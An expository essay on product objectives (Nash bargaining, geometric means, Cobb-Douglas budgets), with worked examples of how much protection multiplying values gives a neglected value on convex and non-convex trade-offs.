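# How much protection a product objective gives a neglected value

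## What a product objective is and the exchange rate it sets between values

A product objective ranks outcomes by multiplying together the levels of several values, such as a household's income and its members' health, or two people's gains from a deal. The outcome with the largest product ranks highest. Economists, bargaining theorists and machine-learning researchers use such rules when they want several goods together and do not trust a simple sum to deliver them. Much of the appeal is that if any level is zero, the product is zero, however high the other levels are. This protection is a good deal weaker than a guarantee that no value will be sacrificed, and how much weaker depends on an exchange rate between the values that the formula fixes in advance.

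### The formula and two ways to rewrite it

Let an outcome have levels $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, one for each value, none of them negative. Its score is

$$V = x_1^{w_1} \cdot x_2^{w_2} \cdots x_n^{w_n}$$

The exponents are the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A weight of zero would remove a value from the product, since any positive number to the power zero is 1.

With equal weights, each exponent is $1/n$ and $V$ is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the levels. For example, levels of 4 and 9 score 6. Taking a root preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the geometric mean ranks outcomes the same way as the plain product. With unequal weights, $V$ is a weighted geometric mean, and the same reasoning applies.

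Taking logarithms gives the other form:

$$\log V = w_1 \log x_1 + w_2 \log x_2 + \dots + w_n \log x_n$$

The logarithm also preserves order, so maximising a product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the levels. Harwood points out in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* that the logarithmic version covers fewer cases, because zero has no logarithm, whereas a product with a zero level is zero. Away from zero, the logarithmic form is easier to think with. Dividing a level by 100 subtracts the same amount from its logarithm whether the level started at a million or at one, and most of what follows comes from that fact.

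### Bargaining, betting and the distrust of sums

The classic use of a product objective is Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950 to describe how two parties should settle on a deal. Each party's level is its gain compared with walking away, and the settlement is the deal with the largest product of gains. When applied to a whole group, the same rule is called Nash social welfare. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), which lists the product among several ways to merge reward scores, cites Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) for the result that no other rule has all of a certain set of attractive properties. These include Pareto optimality (the rule never picks an outcome when another is better for someone and worse for nobody), symmetry between the parties, independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing an option that would have lost anyway changes nothing),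 and scale invariance (measuring one party's gains in different units changes no choice).

Scott Garrabrant makes a broader case for multiplying in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a sequence of online essays. The title refers to a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of "natural features (of the world or the self)". A geometric expectation is a geometric mean weighted by probability. The cluster includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which is a rule for how much of one's money to stake.

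Harwood illustrates the resemblance with a bet on a fair coin that pays ten times the stake on heads and takes the stake on tails. The "values" in the product are the gambler's wealth after heads and the gambler's wealth after tails. Staking everything gives the highest ordinary average of final wealth, but also an even chance of ruin. The geometric average of that plan is zero because one of its two outcomes is zero. Staking 9/20 of the money gives the highest geometric average and leaves the gambler with 55 percent of the money after tails.

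People who choose a product objective are usually worried that a sum will let a high value make up for a neglected one. For example, a sum ranks levels of 0 and 201 above levels of 100 and 100. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) warns that many marginally positive rewards can overshadow one that is critically low, so that the total hardly reflects a low reward for safety. *C-MORAL* (2026), which is about using language models to design molecules with several desirable properties, describes an "implicit sacrifice" in which the model maximises an easy property "by completely violating another". It attributes this to the arithmetic mean and proposes the geometric mean as one of its remedies.

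The worry is sound, but *C-MORAL*'s explanation of it is shakier. Maximizing a sum leads to an extreme when the frontier of reachable combinations bends in towards the origin, and nearly always when the frontier is straight. *C-MORAL* says this happens whenever the frontier is concave, but "concave" normally describes a frontier that bulges outwards, where the maximum can fall in the middle. So a sum does not always drop a value, but it doesn't guarantee that it won't. The product looks like a way to provide that guarantee.

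### Three claims that are easy to run together

One could claim that a product objective keeps any value on the list from ending up at exactly zero, that it keeps any of them from suffering a large loss, or that it ensures nothing of value is lost. These are different claims, and it is easy to argue for the first, which is the weakest, but word the conclusion as if it were one of the others.

The claim about exact zero is correct, on a condition. If at least one reachable outcome has every level above zero, its score is positive, and it beats any outcome that contains a zero. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) keeps to this modest version: maximising the product of payoffs "prevents one player from getting nothing". (Its solver also requires every payoff to stay slightly above zero, so that the logarithm exists. With that requirement in place,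 no objective could have left a player with nothing.)

If every reachable outcome has at least one value at zero, they all score zero, and the product can't distinguish an outcome that destroys one value from one that destroys every value. Harwood runs into the same problem with a gamble in which a population either doubles or dies out. The geometric average is zero whenever extinction has a nonzero probability, so a 1 percent risk and a 99 percent risk get the same score.

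Explicit statements of the claim about large losses are easy to find. *Weighted factor models: consider using the geometric mean*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the geometric mean for scoring careers and charitable causes on several criteria, and argues that it "prevents a high score in one area from compensating for weaknesses elsewhere". *APEX* (2026), a paper on training image-generating models towards several objectives, multiplies three factors to decide which objective to prioritise and calls this "non-compensatory aggregation". It argues that a sum lets a high factor make up for low ones and that "multiplicative aggregation prevents this".

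Neither claim is quite as blunt in context. The forum post also says, correctly, that the geometric mean penalises low values more strongly and that a low score cannot be *linearly* compensated. The factors in *APEX* are training signals, not measures of anyone's welfare, and if none can exceed 1, one low factor does guarantee a low product. But high factors can still compensate for low ones. Factors of 0.1, 1 and 1 multiply to 0.1, while three factors of 0.4 multiply to 0.064, so the uneven case gets the higher priority.

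The forum post's first worked example shows the same thing. It scores three groups of animals from 0 to 10 on six criteria, as possible causes for an advocate in the Netherlands. Working animals get 1 for scale, since the country has hardly any, and high marks for most other criteria. Under the arithmetic mean they come second with 7.10, ahead of companion animals with 5.45. The post objects that working on a cause with almost no scale is pointless, and switches to the geometric mean. Working animals still come second, with 5.50 against 4.81. Scale has a weight of 20 percent, so halving the scale score lowers the total by only about 13 percent. Working animals' scale score would have to fall from 1 to roughly 0.5 before companion animals overtook them.

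The geometric mean does penalize a low score more heavily than the arithmetic mean. In the same post's table of careers, becoming Prime Minister of the Netherlands scores 1 for personal fit. The arithmetic mean puts that job almost level with charity research (7.70 against 7.75), while the geometric mean puts it well behind (5.99 against 7.74). Higher scores on other criteria can still make up for the penalty.

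*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean to train a system that ranks sets of items. According to the paper, this mean makes the reward sensitive to a low score on any objective but "does not guarantee improvement on every objective". *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim, that the product *discourages* assignments that leave someone with very little.

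The claim that nothing of value is lost also depends on the list of values being complete, which no formula can ensure. A value that isn't a factor in the product can fall to zero without changing the score.

### The price of a loss

How large is the penalty? Suppose $x_i$ falls by a small amount, and ask how far $x_j$ must rise to bring the score back. The slope of $V$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i V / x_i$, and with respect to $x_j$ it is $w_j V / x_j$. Dividing the one by the other gives the marginal rate of substitution, the number of units of value $j$ that make up for the loss of one small unit of value $i$:

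$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \cdot \frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

As $x_i$ approaches zero with $x_j$ fixed, the exchange rate grows without limit, so each remaining unit of $x_i$ is worth more and more units of $x_j$. To this extent, a product does protect a value that is nearly gone.

Under a product objective, the percentage exchange rate is constant. A gain of $w_i/w_j$ percent in value $j$ makes up for a 1 percent loss in value $i$, whatever the levels of the two values. One percent of $x_i$ is $x_i/100$ units, so as $x_i$ falls, a 1 percent loss involves fewer units, but the gain in value $j$ needed to offset each unit rises by the same factor. For two equally weighted values, with the second at 100, the numbers are as follows.

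| Level of the shrinking value | Price per unit, in units of the other value | Percentage gain that repays a 1 percent loss | Level of the other value that repays a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 200 |

The second column is the one that people have in mind when they call the product protective. The last two columns do not move.

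Large changes obey the same rule. Dividing $x_i$ by $k$ divides the score by $k^{w_i}$, and multiplying $x_j$ by $m$ multiplies the score by $m^{w_j}$. The trade raises the score whenever

$$m > k^{\,w_i/w_j}$$

With equal weights, that is $m > k$. So levels of (1, 10,001) beat levels of (100, 100), because their product is 10,001 rather than 10,000. The objective ranks this change as an improvement even though the first value has lost 99 percent of its level.

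Each time the first value is divided by 100, the second must rise by the same percentage to offset the loss, however close to zero the first value gets. The fall from 100 to 1 required a hundredfold rise in the second value. A further fall from 1 to 0.01 requires another hundredfold rise, to a little over a million.

Weights change the exchange rate, but it stays constant. If the neglected value has a weight of 0.8 and the other has 0.2, offsetting a division of the neglected value by 100 requires the other to grow by a factor of $100^4$, or a hundred million. This strongly protects the neglected value but weakens protection for the other, whose division by 100 can be offset by multiplying the neglected value by only $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2.

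A product objective stops trading away the first value only when the second cannot rise enough to make up for the loss. If (100, 100) is reachable and the second value can never exceed 10,000, then maximizing the product cannot leave the first below 1, because the product would be less than the 10,000 available at (100, 100). This limit comes from the feasible set, the collection of combinations that can occur. Splitting a fixed budget is the most favorable case of this kind for the neglected value.

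The constant percentage rate also follows from scale invariance, the requirement that a change of units never alter a choice. Suppose a certain gain in health exactly offsets a fall in income from 100 to 1. If income is recorded in units a hundred times larger, the same fall becomes 1 to 0.01. Since the choice can't depend on the units, the same gain in health must also offset a fall from 1 to 0.01 in the original units, where income was already very low. A rule that ignores units can use only ratios. Scale invariance therefore lets people apply the rule without comparing one person's gains with another's, but it also prevents the rule from treating levels near zero as special.

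*The Nash bargaining solution* describes the same balance. At the point where the parties settle, the ratio of their utilities equals the ratio of their marginal utilities (what each would gain from a little more of the pie). Shifting a little of the pie from one party to the other would therefore raise one's utility by the same percentage as it lowered the other's.

The unusual steepness that some of the literature describes near zero depends on how the score is written. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024), on algorithms that learn to serve several agents fairly, notes that the geometric mean is not Lipschitz where utilities are small, meaning that there is no ceiling on how much it can change per unit of change in its inputs. With two levels, its slope in $x_i$ is half the square root of $x_j/x_i$, which grows without limit as $x_i$ approaches zero.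 The same paper observes that the plain product is Lipschitz when every level lies between 0 and 1. The product and the geometric mean still rank outcomes identically and have the same marginal rate of substitution, so the extra steepness gives a neglected value no more protection, although it matters to a learning algorithm.

### More values, cheaper losses

So far one value has had to pay for the loss of another. When the list is longer, the others can share the bill. If value $i$ falls by a factor of $k$ and every other value grows by the same factor $m$, the score rises whenever

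$$m > k^{\,w_i/(1-w_i)}$$

since the others have a combined weight of $1 - w_i$. With $n$ equally weighted values the exponent is $1/(n-1)$.

If one value falls by 99.9 percent, the product is divided by 1,000, and the other values must grow to restore it. With two values, the other must grow a thousandfold. With more values, if the rest grow equally, each must grow by a factor of about 5.6 when there are five values in total, by a factor of about 2.15 when there are ten, and by about 7 percent when there are a hundred. For example, if ten values all start at 100, an outcome with one value at 0.1 and the other nine at 216 scores slightly higher than the starting point.

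The exchange rate between any two of the values has not changed, so a single value would still have to grow a thousandfold to offset the loss alone. But many real changes affect several values at once. Economic growth that doubled nine of ten values would come close to offsetting a thousandfold fall in the tenth. Adding values to the list therefore lowers the weight of each one and makes each easier to sacrifice, even though it seems like the careful thing to do.

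### Negative levels, and where to put zero

All of this assumes that every level is zero or more. With negative levels, the product can rank worse outcomes higher. Two negatives multiply to a positive, so (−10, −10) scores the same as (10, 10), and (−20, −20) scores higher than both. If only one level is negative, raising the other lowers the score, so moving from (−1, 100) to (−1, 200) changes it from −100 to −200. Fractional exponents can also leave the score undefined, because a negative number has no real square root. Nash bargaining avoids these problems by first excluding every deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal.

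The forum post on weighted factor models advises against using the geometric mean for data with negative values. Such data include the social impact of a harmful career and any criterion scored as a difference from the average, since about half of those scores tend to be negative.

One can always make the numbers positive by adding a constant. Adding 50 to one value in every outcome doesn't change the ranking under a sum, but it changes the ratios between outcomes, and a product's ranking depends only on those ratios. So somebody has to decide which level counts as zero, and that decision can determine the ranking.

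If the builder of the objective regards a level of 1 in the first value as total loss, they can subtract 1 from that value before multiplying. The outcomes (1, 10,001) and (100, 100) then become (0, 10,001) and (99, 100), so the lopsided outcome scores 0 and the balanced one scores 9,900. But the new zero point has the same weakness as the old one. An original level of 1.01 now counts as 0.01, and an outcome with that level scores higher than the balanced one once its second value passes 990,000.

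A score can be zero merely because of how it was scaled. A common method sets the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1. The forum post warns against combining this method with a geometric mean, since the worst candidate in a strong field would get a zero it does not deserve. *OneTrans-GSR* rescales scores this way and then keeps each one above a small positive constant, so that coming last on one objective does not wipe out the whole reward. That is sensible, but it removes the product's one guarantee, that a candidate with a zero on any objective cannot beat a candidate with positive scores on all of them. With three equally weighted objectives, a candidate with adjusted scores of 0.1, 1 and 1 has a geometric mean of about 0.46 and beats a candidate with 0.4 on all three.

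## Splitting a fixed budget: where the product guarantees each value a share

When several values share a limited budget of money, time or land, none can grow very far by taking from another, so a neglected value does much better than one would expect from the exchange rate alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 dollars to split, and each one's utility is proportional to the money they get. Maximizing a weighted sum gives everything to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split scores the same, including 100 dollars for Alice and nothing for Bob. No choice of weights makes an even split score higher than both extremes. With a product and equal weights, the even split scores highest, since 50 times 50 is 2,500, while 60 times 40 is 2,400 and 99 times 1 is 99. With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, the product is highest when Alice gets 70 dollars and Bob gets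 30.

*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a daycare center dividing two packs of chocolates and two packs of gummy bears between Alice and Bob. Alice values a pack of chocolates at 100 and a pack of gummy bears at 15, while Bob values them at 1 and 10. The sum of their utilities is highest, at 230, when Alice gets all four packs, though giving Bob the gummy bears would lower it by only 10. The product is highest when Alice gets the chocolates and Bob gets the gummy bears, for utilities of 200 and 20.

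### The budget-share rule

The 70–30 split is one case of a general formula. Let $B$ be the budget, $p_i$ the cost of one unit of value $i$, and $s_i = p_i x_i$ the money that goes to it. In logarithms, the score is

$$\log V = \sum_i w_i \log s_i - \sum_i w_i \log p_i$$

The second sum is the same however the money is split, so the prices have no bearing on the best split. Moving a small amount of money from value $j$ to value $i$ changes the first sum at the rate $w_i/s_i - w_j/s_j$. At the best split no such move helps, which means that this rate is zero for every pair and spending is proportional to weight. Because the weights add up to 1, $s_i = w_i B$, and therefore

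$$x_i = \frac{w_i B}{p_i}$$

Economists call the product the Cobb–Douglas utility function, and its best-known property is constant budget shares. When the price of bread changes, a consumer with these preferences still spends the same fraction of income on bread and buys the same number of nails.

In 1997 Frank Kelly applied the weighted rule to communication networks, with payments as the weights. According to ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, he found that a network maximises its users' total utility by sharing capacity in proportion to what each chooses to pay, if their utilities are concave (extra speed is worth less to a user the more they already have).

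The formula fixes a value's share of the spending, but the amount that share buys can still fall sharply if the price rises. With a budget of 100 dollars, equal weights and a price of 1 dollar per unit, two values get 50 units each. If the price of the first rises to 100 dollars, it still gets 50 dollars, which now buy half a unit, while the second stays at 50 units. The even split still gives the highest score. At either price, moving 5 dollars from the second value to the first would raise the first by 10 percent and cut the second by 10 percent. Since 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99, the move would lower the score.

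A fixed share of the spending keeps a value funded even when it becomes expensive to improve, whereas an unweighted sum would have dropped it altogether. But the share doesn't protect the level the value reaches, which is what most people care about when the value is something like health or clean water.

### A guaranteed share on every convex set

A budget is one example of a convex feasible set, meaning that any mixture of two reachable combinations is also reachable. For instance, if (100, 0) and (0, 100) are reachable, so are (50, 50) and (90, 10). On any convex set, a product objective guarantees each value a definite fraction of the most it could have.

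Let $x^*$ be the reachable combination with the highest product, and suppose that all its levels are positive. Then every reachable combination $x$ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{x_i}{x_i^*} \le 1$$

To prove it, start at $x^*$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $x$. The resulting mixture, $(1-t)x^* + t x$, is reachable because the set is convex. At $t = 0$, the logarithm of the score changes at the rate

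$$\sum_i w_i \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{x_i^*} = \sum_i w_i \frac{x_i}{x_i^*} - 1$$

If this were positive, a small step towards $x$ would raise the score, so $x^*$ would not be the best combination. It is therefore zero or negative, which is the inequality.

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so each one on its own is at most 1. Now choose $x$ to be the combination that is best for value $i$, however badly it treats the others, and write $M_i$ for the level that value $i$ reaches there. The $i$th term gives

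$$x_i^* \ge w_i M_i$$

A value with a weight of 0.3 gets at least 30 percent of its maximum in the selected outcome. This sets a positive floor, unlike the rule against exact zero.

*Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) proves the equal-weight version for dividing goods and for any decision with a common outcome, such as an election or a company's choice of strategy. The proof requires the feasible set to be compact (closed and bounded), so that a best outcome exists. It also relaxes convexity a little, since a mixture need not be reachable if some reachable combination is at least as good for everyone. In the paper's example, neither of two people can use more than half of a resource. Giving all of it to one or the other yields (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5). If the whole resource has to be handed out, no division yields the mixture (0.25, 0.25), but an even split yields (0.5, 0.5), which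 is better for both.

The assumption that $x^*$ has no zeros holds if every value can be positive somewhere. Mixing the best combination for each value in proportion to the weights gives each value at least $w_i M_i$, so the mixture has a positive product, and so does the optimum. This shows that an outcome giving each value its share exists, but we need the argument about small steps to show that the product selects one.

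Huang and colleagues prove the guarantee for divisible goods by comparing percentage gains and losses. Suppose there are $N$ people with equal weights, and Bob has less than $1/N$ of the utility he would get from owning everything. If we take 1 percent of everyone's bundle, including Bob's, each of the $N$ people loses 1 percent of their utility, so the product falls by about $N$ percent. Giving what we took to Bob adds 1 percent of his maximum utility, which is more than $N$ percent of what he has, so the product rises overall. The exchange rate is the same one that let a hundredfold gain offset a hundredfold loss, but here a person far below their maximum can gain a large percentage while everyone else loses a small one.

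Convexity also changes the earlier choice between (100, 100) and (1, 10,001), where the lopsided option had the slightly higher product. If mixtures of the two are also reachable, one of them is (50.5, 5,050.5), with a product of about 255,000, compared with about 10,000 for each original option. The first value then keeps a little over half of its possible 100. Without the mixtures, the proof no longer holds, and maximizing the product can push a value towards zero.

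Geometrically, the inequality places the whole feasible set on or under a straight budget line that touches it at $x^*$, so every convex problem is a budget problem with some of the options missing. Each value gets exactly its guaranteed share when the frontier is straight, and more when it bulges outwards. For example, if Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their money, they still split the 100 dollars evenly, but each has a utility of 7.07, which is 71 percent of the maximum of 10 rather than 50 percent. In the daycare example, Alice gets 200 of a possible 230 and Bob gets 20 of a possible 22, because they like different sweets.

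### The same guarantee in bargaining theory and fair division

Bargaining theorists reached this guarantee by considering a lottery. If two negotiators can't agree and toss a coin to decide who dictates the deal, each has an even chance of their favorite outcome, so each can expect at least half of their maximum gain. A settlement that gave either of them less than that expected gain would be hard to defend. In 1981 Joel Sobel made it a formal requirement that a settlement give each side at least as much as the coin toss, under the name midpoint domination. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, count it among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms.

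Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that the Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anbarci and Sun extended the result to unequal weights in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2012). In their two-party version, one party becomes dictator with probability $\alpha$ and the other with probability $1-\alpha$, and the only rule that qualifies is the product with those probabilities as weights.

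The proof starts with a straight frontier, where the guaranteed shares use up the whole budget, so any rule that provides them must select the same point as the product. Any other convex set fits under a straight frontier that touches it at the product's choice. Shrinking the larger set to the smaller one removes only options the rule did not select, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the choice stays the same.

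This guaranteed share is a stronger argument for multiplying than the one about zeros. Many formulas give an outcome the worst possible score when a value is at zero. But any rule that picks the unique top outcome of one fixed ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so no ranking except the product's can guarantee each value its share of the maximum on every convex set.

de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, characterises the product by midpoint domination and a different companion axiom, and notes a limit to the guarantee. Let the feasible set be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The product selects (1, 1). If the first party dictated, the outcome would be (2, 0), and if the second did, it would be (1, 1). The average of these is (1.5, 0.5), so the first party would do better with a coin toss than with the product.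 This party still gets half of its maximum of 2. What fails is a stronger form of the axiom, which also counts what a party would receive while the other was dictating. De Clippel excludes such cases by assuming that one party can always give up some utility to raise the other's.

Guaranteeing each party a share of its own maximum is also different from giving all parties equal gains. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, uses a set in which one party can gain at most 1, the other can gain at most some larger number, and the frontier between these extremes is straight. If the larger number is 9, maximizing the sum gives (0, 9) and maximizing the product gives (0.5, 4.5). Equal gains would give each party 0.9, only 10 percent of the second party's maximum. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*,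 describe a compromise that gets as close to equal gains as possible while leaving every party its share.

In fair division, the study of how to share goods among people with different tastes, the corresponding requirement is proportionality, which says that each of $n$ people should receive a bundle worth at least $1/n$ of what the whole collection is worth to them. For people with unequal entitlements $w_i$, *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) defines the proportional share as $w_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is person $i$'s value for the whole collection. This is the floor derived above.

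### How small the share can be

The guaranteed fractions add up to 1. Each value is guaranteed 50 percent of its maximum when there are two equally weighted values, 10 percent when there are ten, and 0.1 percent when there are 1,000.

When a thousand people share a million dollars, 0.1 percent is the most anyone could reasonably ask for. That share looks less reasonable when one value competes with many values that can all be satisfied together. Suppose a region has 1,000 square kilometers of land that can be either wetland or farmland. One value is proportional to the area of wetland, and the other 999 are proportional to the area of farmland. Maximizing the product with equal weights leaves one square kilometer of wetland. The wetland value then gets 0.1 percent of its maximum, exactly the share the theorem guarantees, while the other 999 values each get 99.9 percent of theirs.

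A value's protection therefore depends partly on how many other values need the same resource. If 100 of the 1,000 values depended on the wetland, it would keep 100 square kilometers. This follows from the same inequality, which implies that no reachable outcome can raise every member of a group with combined weight $W$ above $1/W$ times that member's current level. Ebadian and colleagues work with the equal-weight version of this condition, called the core, which prevents a decision from neglecting a whole group as badly as it may neglect one member. But the result also depends on how someone lists the values. Entering the wetland's birds, fish and flood protection as three values instead of one triples the area that survives.

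One can give a vulnerable value a larger weight. A weight of 0.5 would preserve half of the wetland but leave every other value with a smaller guarantee. At most one value on any list can be guaranteed more than half of its maximum.

The floor is also only a fraction of the maximum possible. If a drought cuts the largest possible wetland to a tenth of its former size, the guaranteed area falls to a tenth as well. The formula doesn't account for the minimum area the birds need to breed.

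### When zero is the status quo

So far, zero has meant having nothing. In Nash bargaining, it means the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The parties consider only deals that leave nobody below that point, so if it is the status quo, no party can end up worse off than it is today.

That is a far stronger promise than a bar on extinction. If the level of a value is the size of an animal population and zero means that the species is gone, the bar on exact zero forbids only the loss of the last animal. If zero means the present population, even a small decline is out of the question. Most of this strength comes from the exclusion of deals that hurt somebody, and any objective would keep the parties at or above the status quo if it had to choose from the same restricted list. The product adds a share of the improvement. With $d_i$ for the status quo and $M_i$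 for the best level that value $i$ can reach without pushing another value below its own status quo, the guarantee on a convex set becomes

$$x_i^* - d_i \ge w_i (M_i - d_i)$$

Suppose Alice has 60 dollars and Bob has 20, and by working together they could have 100 between them. Maximizing the product of their totals splits the money evenly, so Alice loses 10 dollars by cooperating. Maximizing the product of their gains over the status quo splits only the extra 20 dollars evenly, so Alice ends with 70 and Bob with 30. This protects Alice better, at Bob's expense. If Alice had started with 79 dollars and Bob with 1, they would finish with 89 and 11. When the zero point is the status quo, a value already in a poor state gets a share of future gains but no help in catching up.

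The choice of status quo therefore matters a great deal. If a factory is free to pollute until it reaches an agreement with its neighbors, they have to pay it to stop, whereas if the starting point is clean air, the factory has to pay them to be allowed to pollute.

A strict status quo can also stop the objective from distinguishing between outcomes. Standard bargaining theory assumes that some deal leaves everybody strictly better off. With a thousand values, there may well be one that can't rise above its present level, and then every permitted outcome scores zero. The builder can take that value out of the product and forbid any decline in it, but then the prohibition, rather than the product, protects it.

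Ebadian and colleagues suggest setting each value's zero point at the lowest level it could have in any outcome. Suppose a value with a weight of 0.1 can never fall below 40 or rise above 100. The ordinary guarantee of 10 percent of the maximum adds nothing, because the value could never fall to 10 anyway. Measuring from 40 instead guarantees the value a tenth of the remaining 60, which puts it at 46 or higher.

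### One hat and a coin toss

Many things can't be divided. If Alice and Bob both want the same hat, and having it is worth 1 to either of them, the only outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a product of zero, so the product objective ranks them equally, and neither outcome gives both people half of their maximum.

A lottery makes the problem convex. If Alice gets the hat with probability $q$, the expected utilities are $q$ for her and $1-q$ for Bob, which behave like shares of a budget. The product of the expected utilities is highest when $q$ equals Alice's weight, so with equal weights they toss a fair coin. Each person then has an expected utility of one half, as the theorem guarantees.

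The theorem was about expected utilities, but once the coin lands, one of them has no hat and a utility of zero. In Harwood's betting example, the gambler's wealth after heads and after tails were separate factors, so a plan with a chance of ruin scored zero. Here, each person's utilities are averaged over heads and tails before being multiplied, so the score does not reflect the certainty that someone will end up with nothing.

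One could instead multiply the utilities within each outcome and then average the products. A zero in any possible outcome then counts against the lottery. But for the hat, every lottery scores zero under this rule, even one that gives Alice the hat with certainty, so the rule offers no reason to toss a coin. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (2026) likewise applies the weighted product to what people actually receive when the items are indivisible. As *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* (2025) observes, somebody gets no item whenever there are more people than items, and all allocations then tie at zero.

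The product of expected utilities also ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. Standard expected-utility theory never allows this, because a gamble can't be better than its best prize. Suppose the coin has given the hat to Alice and somebody applies the objective again. Alice's expected utility is now 1 and Bob's is 0, so the score is zero, while a new toss would score one half. Another toss will score higher after every result, so Alice and Bob have to commit to the first result and ignore the objective afterwards.

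Researchers in fair division treat fairness before the draw and fairness after it as separate requirements. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (2026) builds on a proof that two people dividing a mixture of goods and chores can always find a lottery that is envy-free before the draw and satisfies a relaxed form of envy-freeness after it. From such lotteries it derives allocations in which payments can remove the remaining envy. For example, if the hat is worth 10 dollars to both Alice and Bob, the winner can pay the loser 5 dollars, so that each ends up with 5 dollars of value.

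Repetition also helps. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for each of ten hats, Bob has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting none. A single irreversible draw lacks this protection. Suppose a safe policy holds two values at 40 each, while a gamble gives (100, 0) or (0, 100) with equal probability. The gamble's expected levels are 50 and 50, so the product of expectations ranks it above the safe policy, even though it is certain to leave one of the two values at zero.

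## Trade-offs in which the product pushes a value towards zero

The guaranteed share depends on convexity, which many real trade-offs lack. Suppose a language club has 100 hours of teaching a week to share equally among its members. It values both the teaching each member gets and the number of possible conversation partners, which it measures by counting pairs of members. With 10 members, each gets 10 hours and there are 45 pairs, so the product is 450. With 100 members, each gets one hour and there are 4,950 pairs, so the product is 4,950. With 1,000 members, each gets six minutes and the product is nearly 50,000. A club that maximizes this product will admit as many members as it can, which pushes each member's teaching time towards zero.

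The reason is that cutting each member's teaching to a tenth makes room for ten times as many members, who form about a hundred times as many pairs. Leaving out constants, the frontier is $y = 1/x^2$, and the product of the two values is

$$x \cdot \frac{1}{x^2} = \frac{1}{x}$$

which rises as $x$ shrinks.

| Level of $x$ | Level of $y$ | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
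| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

The product is therefore highest at the smallest positive $x$ available. If there is no smallest one, the product has no maximum, because halving $x$ always doubles the score. An outcome with $x$ at exactly zero would still score zero, below every row of the table, but this does not stop the product objective from pushing $x$ towards zero.

Ebadian and colleagues illustrate a missing maximum with one person who can receive any fraction of a good less than the whole. The score can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. This matters little, since 0.999 of the good is almost as good as all of it. The missing maximum matters much more on $y = 1/x^2$, because the score has no upper limit and every improvement requires a smaller $x$. A program that searches for the best outcome will return whatever lower bound on $x$ its author wrote into the code, such as 0.000001,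 as the best level of $x$.

A plain sum does no better here. If $x$ can range from 0.01 to 1, both the sum and the product select (0.01, 10,000).

### Which frontiers do this

Whether the product lowers $x$ at a given point depends on how the frontier compares with the percentage exchange rate, $w_x/w_y$. The product lowers $x$ wherever a 1 percent cut in $x$ buys more than $w_x/w_y$ percent of $y$, or in symbols, wherever

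$$-\frac{x}{y} \cdot \frac{dy}{dx} > \frac{w_x}{w_y}$$

On $y = 1/x^2$ the left side is 2 everywhere. With equal weights the right side is 1, so the product keeps lowering $x$.

Giving $x$ more weight does not fix this, because on this frontier the weights only change which value the product sacrifices. With weights of 2/3 on $x$ and 1/3 on $y$, every point on the frontier gets the same score, $x^{2/3} \cdot (1/x^2)^{1/3} = 1$. With weights of 0.8 on $x$ and 0.2 on $y$, the score is $x^{0.8} \cdot (1/x^2)^{0.2} = x^{0.4}$, which rises with $x$. Maximizing the product then raises $x$ as far as possible, and if $x$ has no upper limit, $y$ falls towards zero.

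The test applies one point at a time, so passing it at today's levels doesn't guarantee that the product will protect $x$ at lower ones. Suppose that between $x = 1$ and $x = 0.1$ a 1 percent cut in $x$ raises $y$ by only half a percent, but that below 0.1 it raises $y$ by 2 percent. Starting from (1, 1), the score first falls, to about 0.32 at $x = 0.1$. It then rises, passing its starting value at about $x = 0.03$ and reaching 3.16 at $x = 0.01$, where $y$ is 316. Somebody who tries only small changes from (1, 1) will therefore conclude that the product protects $x$, even though maximizing it over the whole frontier would sacrifice $x$.

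### Why the guaranteed share no longer applies

On a convex set, $x$ always stops falling before it reaches zero. The frontier is straight or bulges outwards, so each unit of $x$ given up adds no more to $y$ than the unit before it, while the gain in $y$ needed to keep the product from falling grows with each unit. When $x$ and $y$ add up to 100, for example, a 1 percent cut in $x$ raises $y$ by 1 percent at the even split but by only about 0.11 percent at $x = 10$.

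The frontier $y = 1/x^2$ bends the other way. The outcomes (1, 1) and (0.1, 100) are both on it, but their midpoint, (0.55, 50.5), is out of reach because the highest feasible $y$ at $x = 0.55$ is about 3.3. The proof of the guaranteed share relies on a small step from the selected outcome straight towards another one. Here, any such step immediately leaves the feasible set, so the proof doesn't apply.

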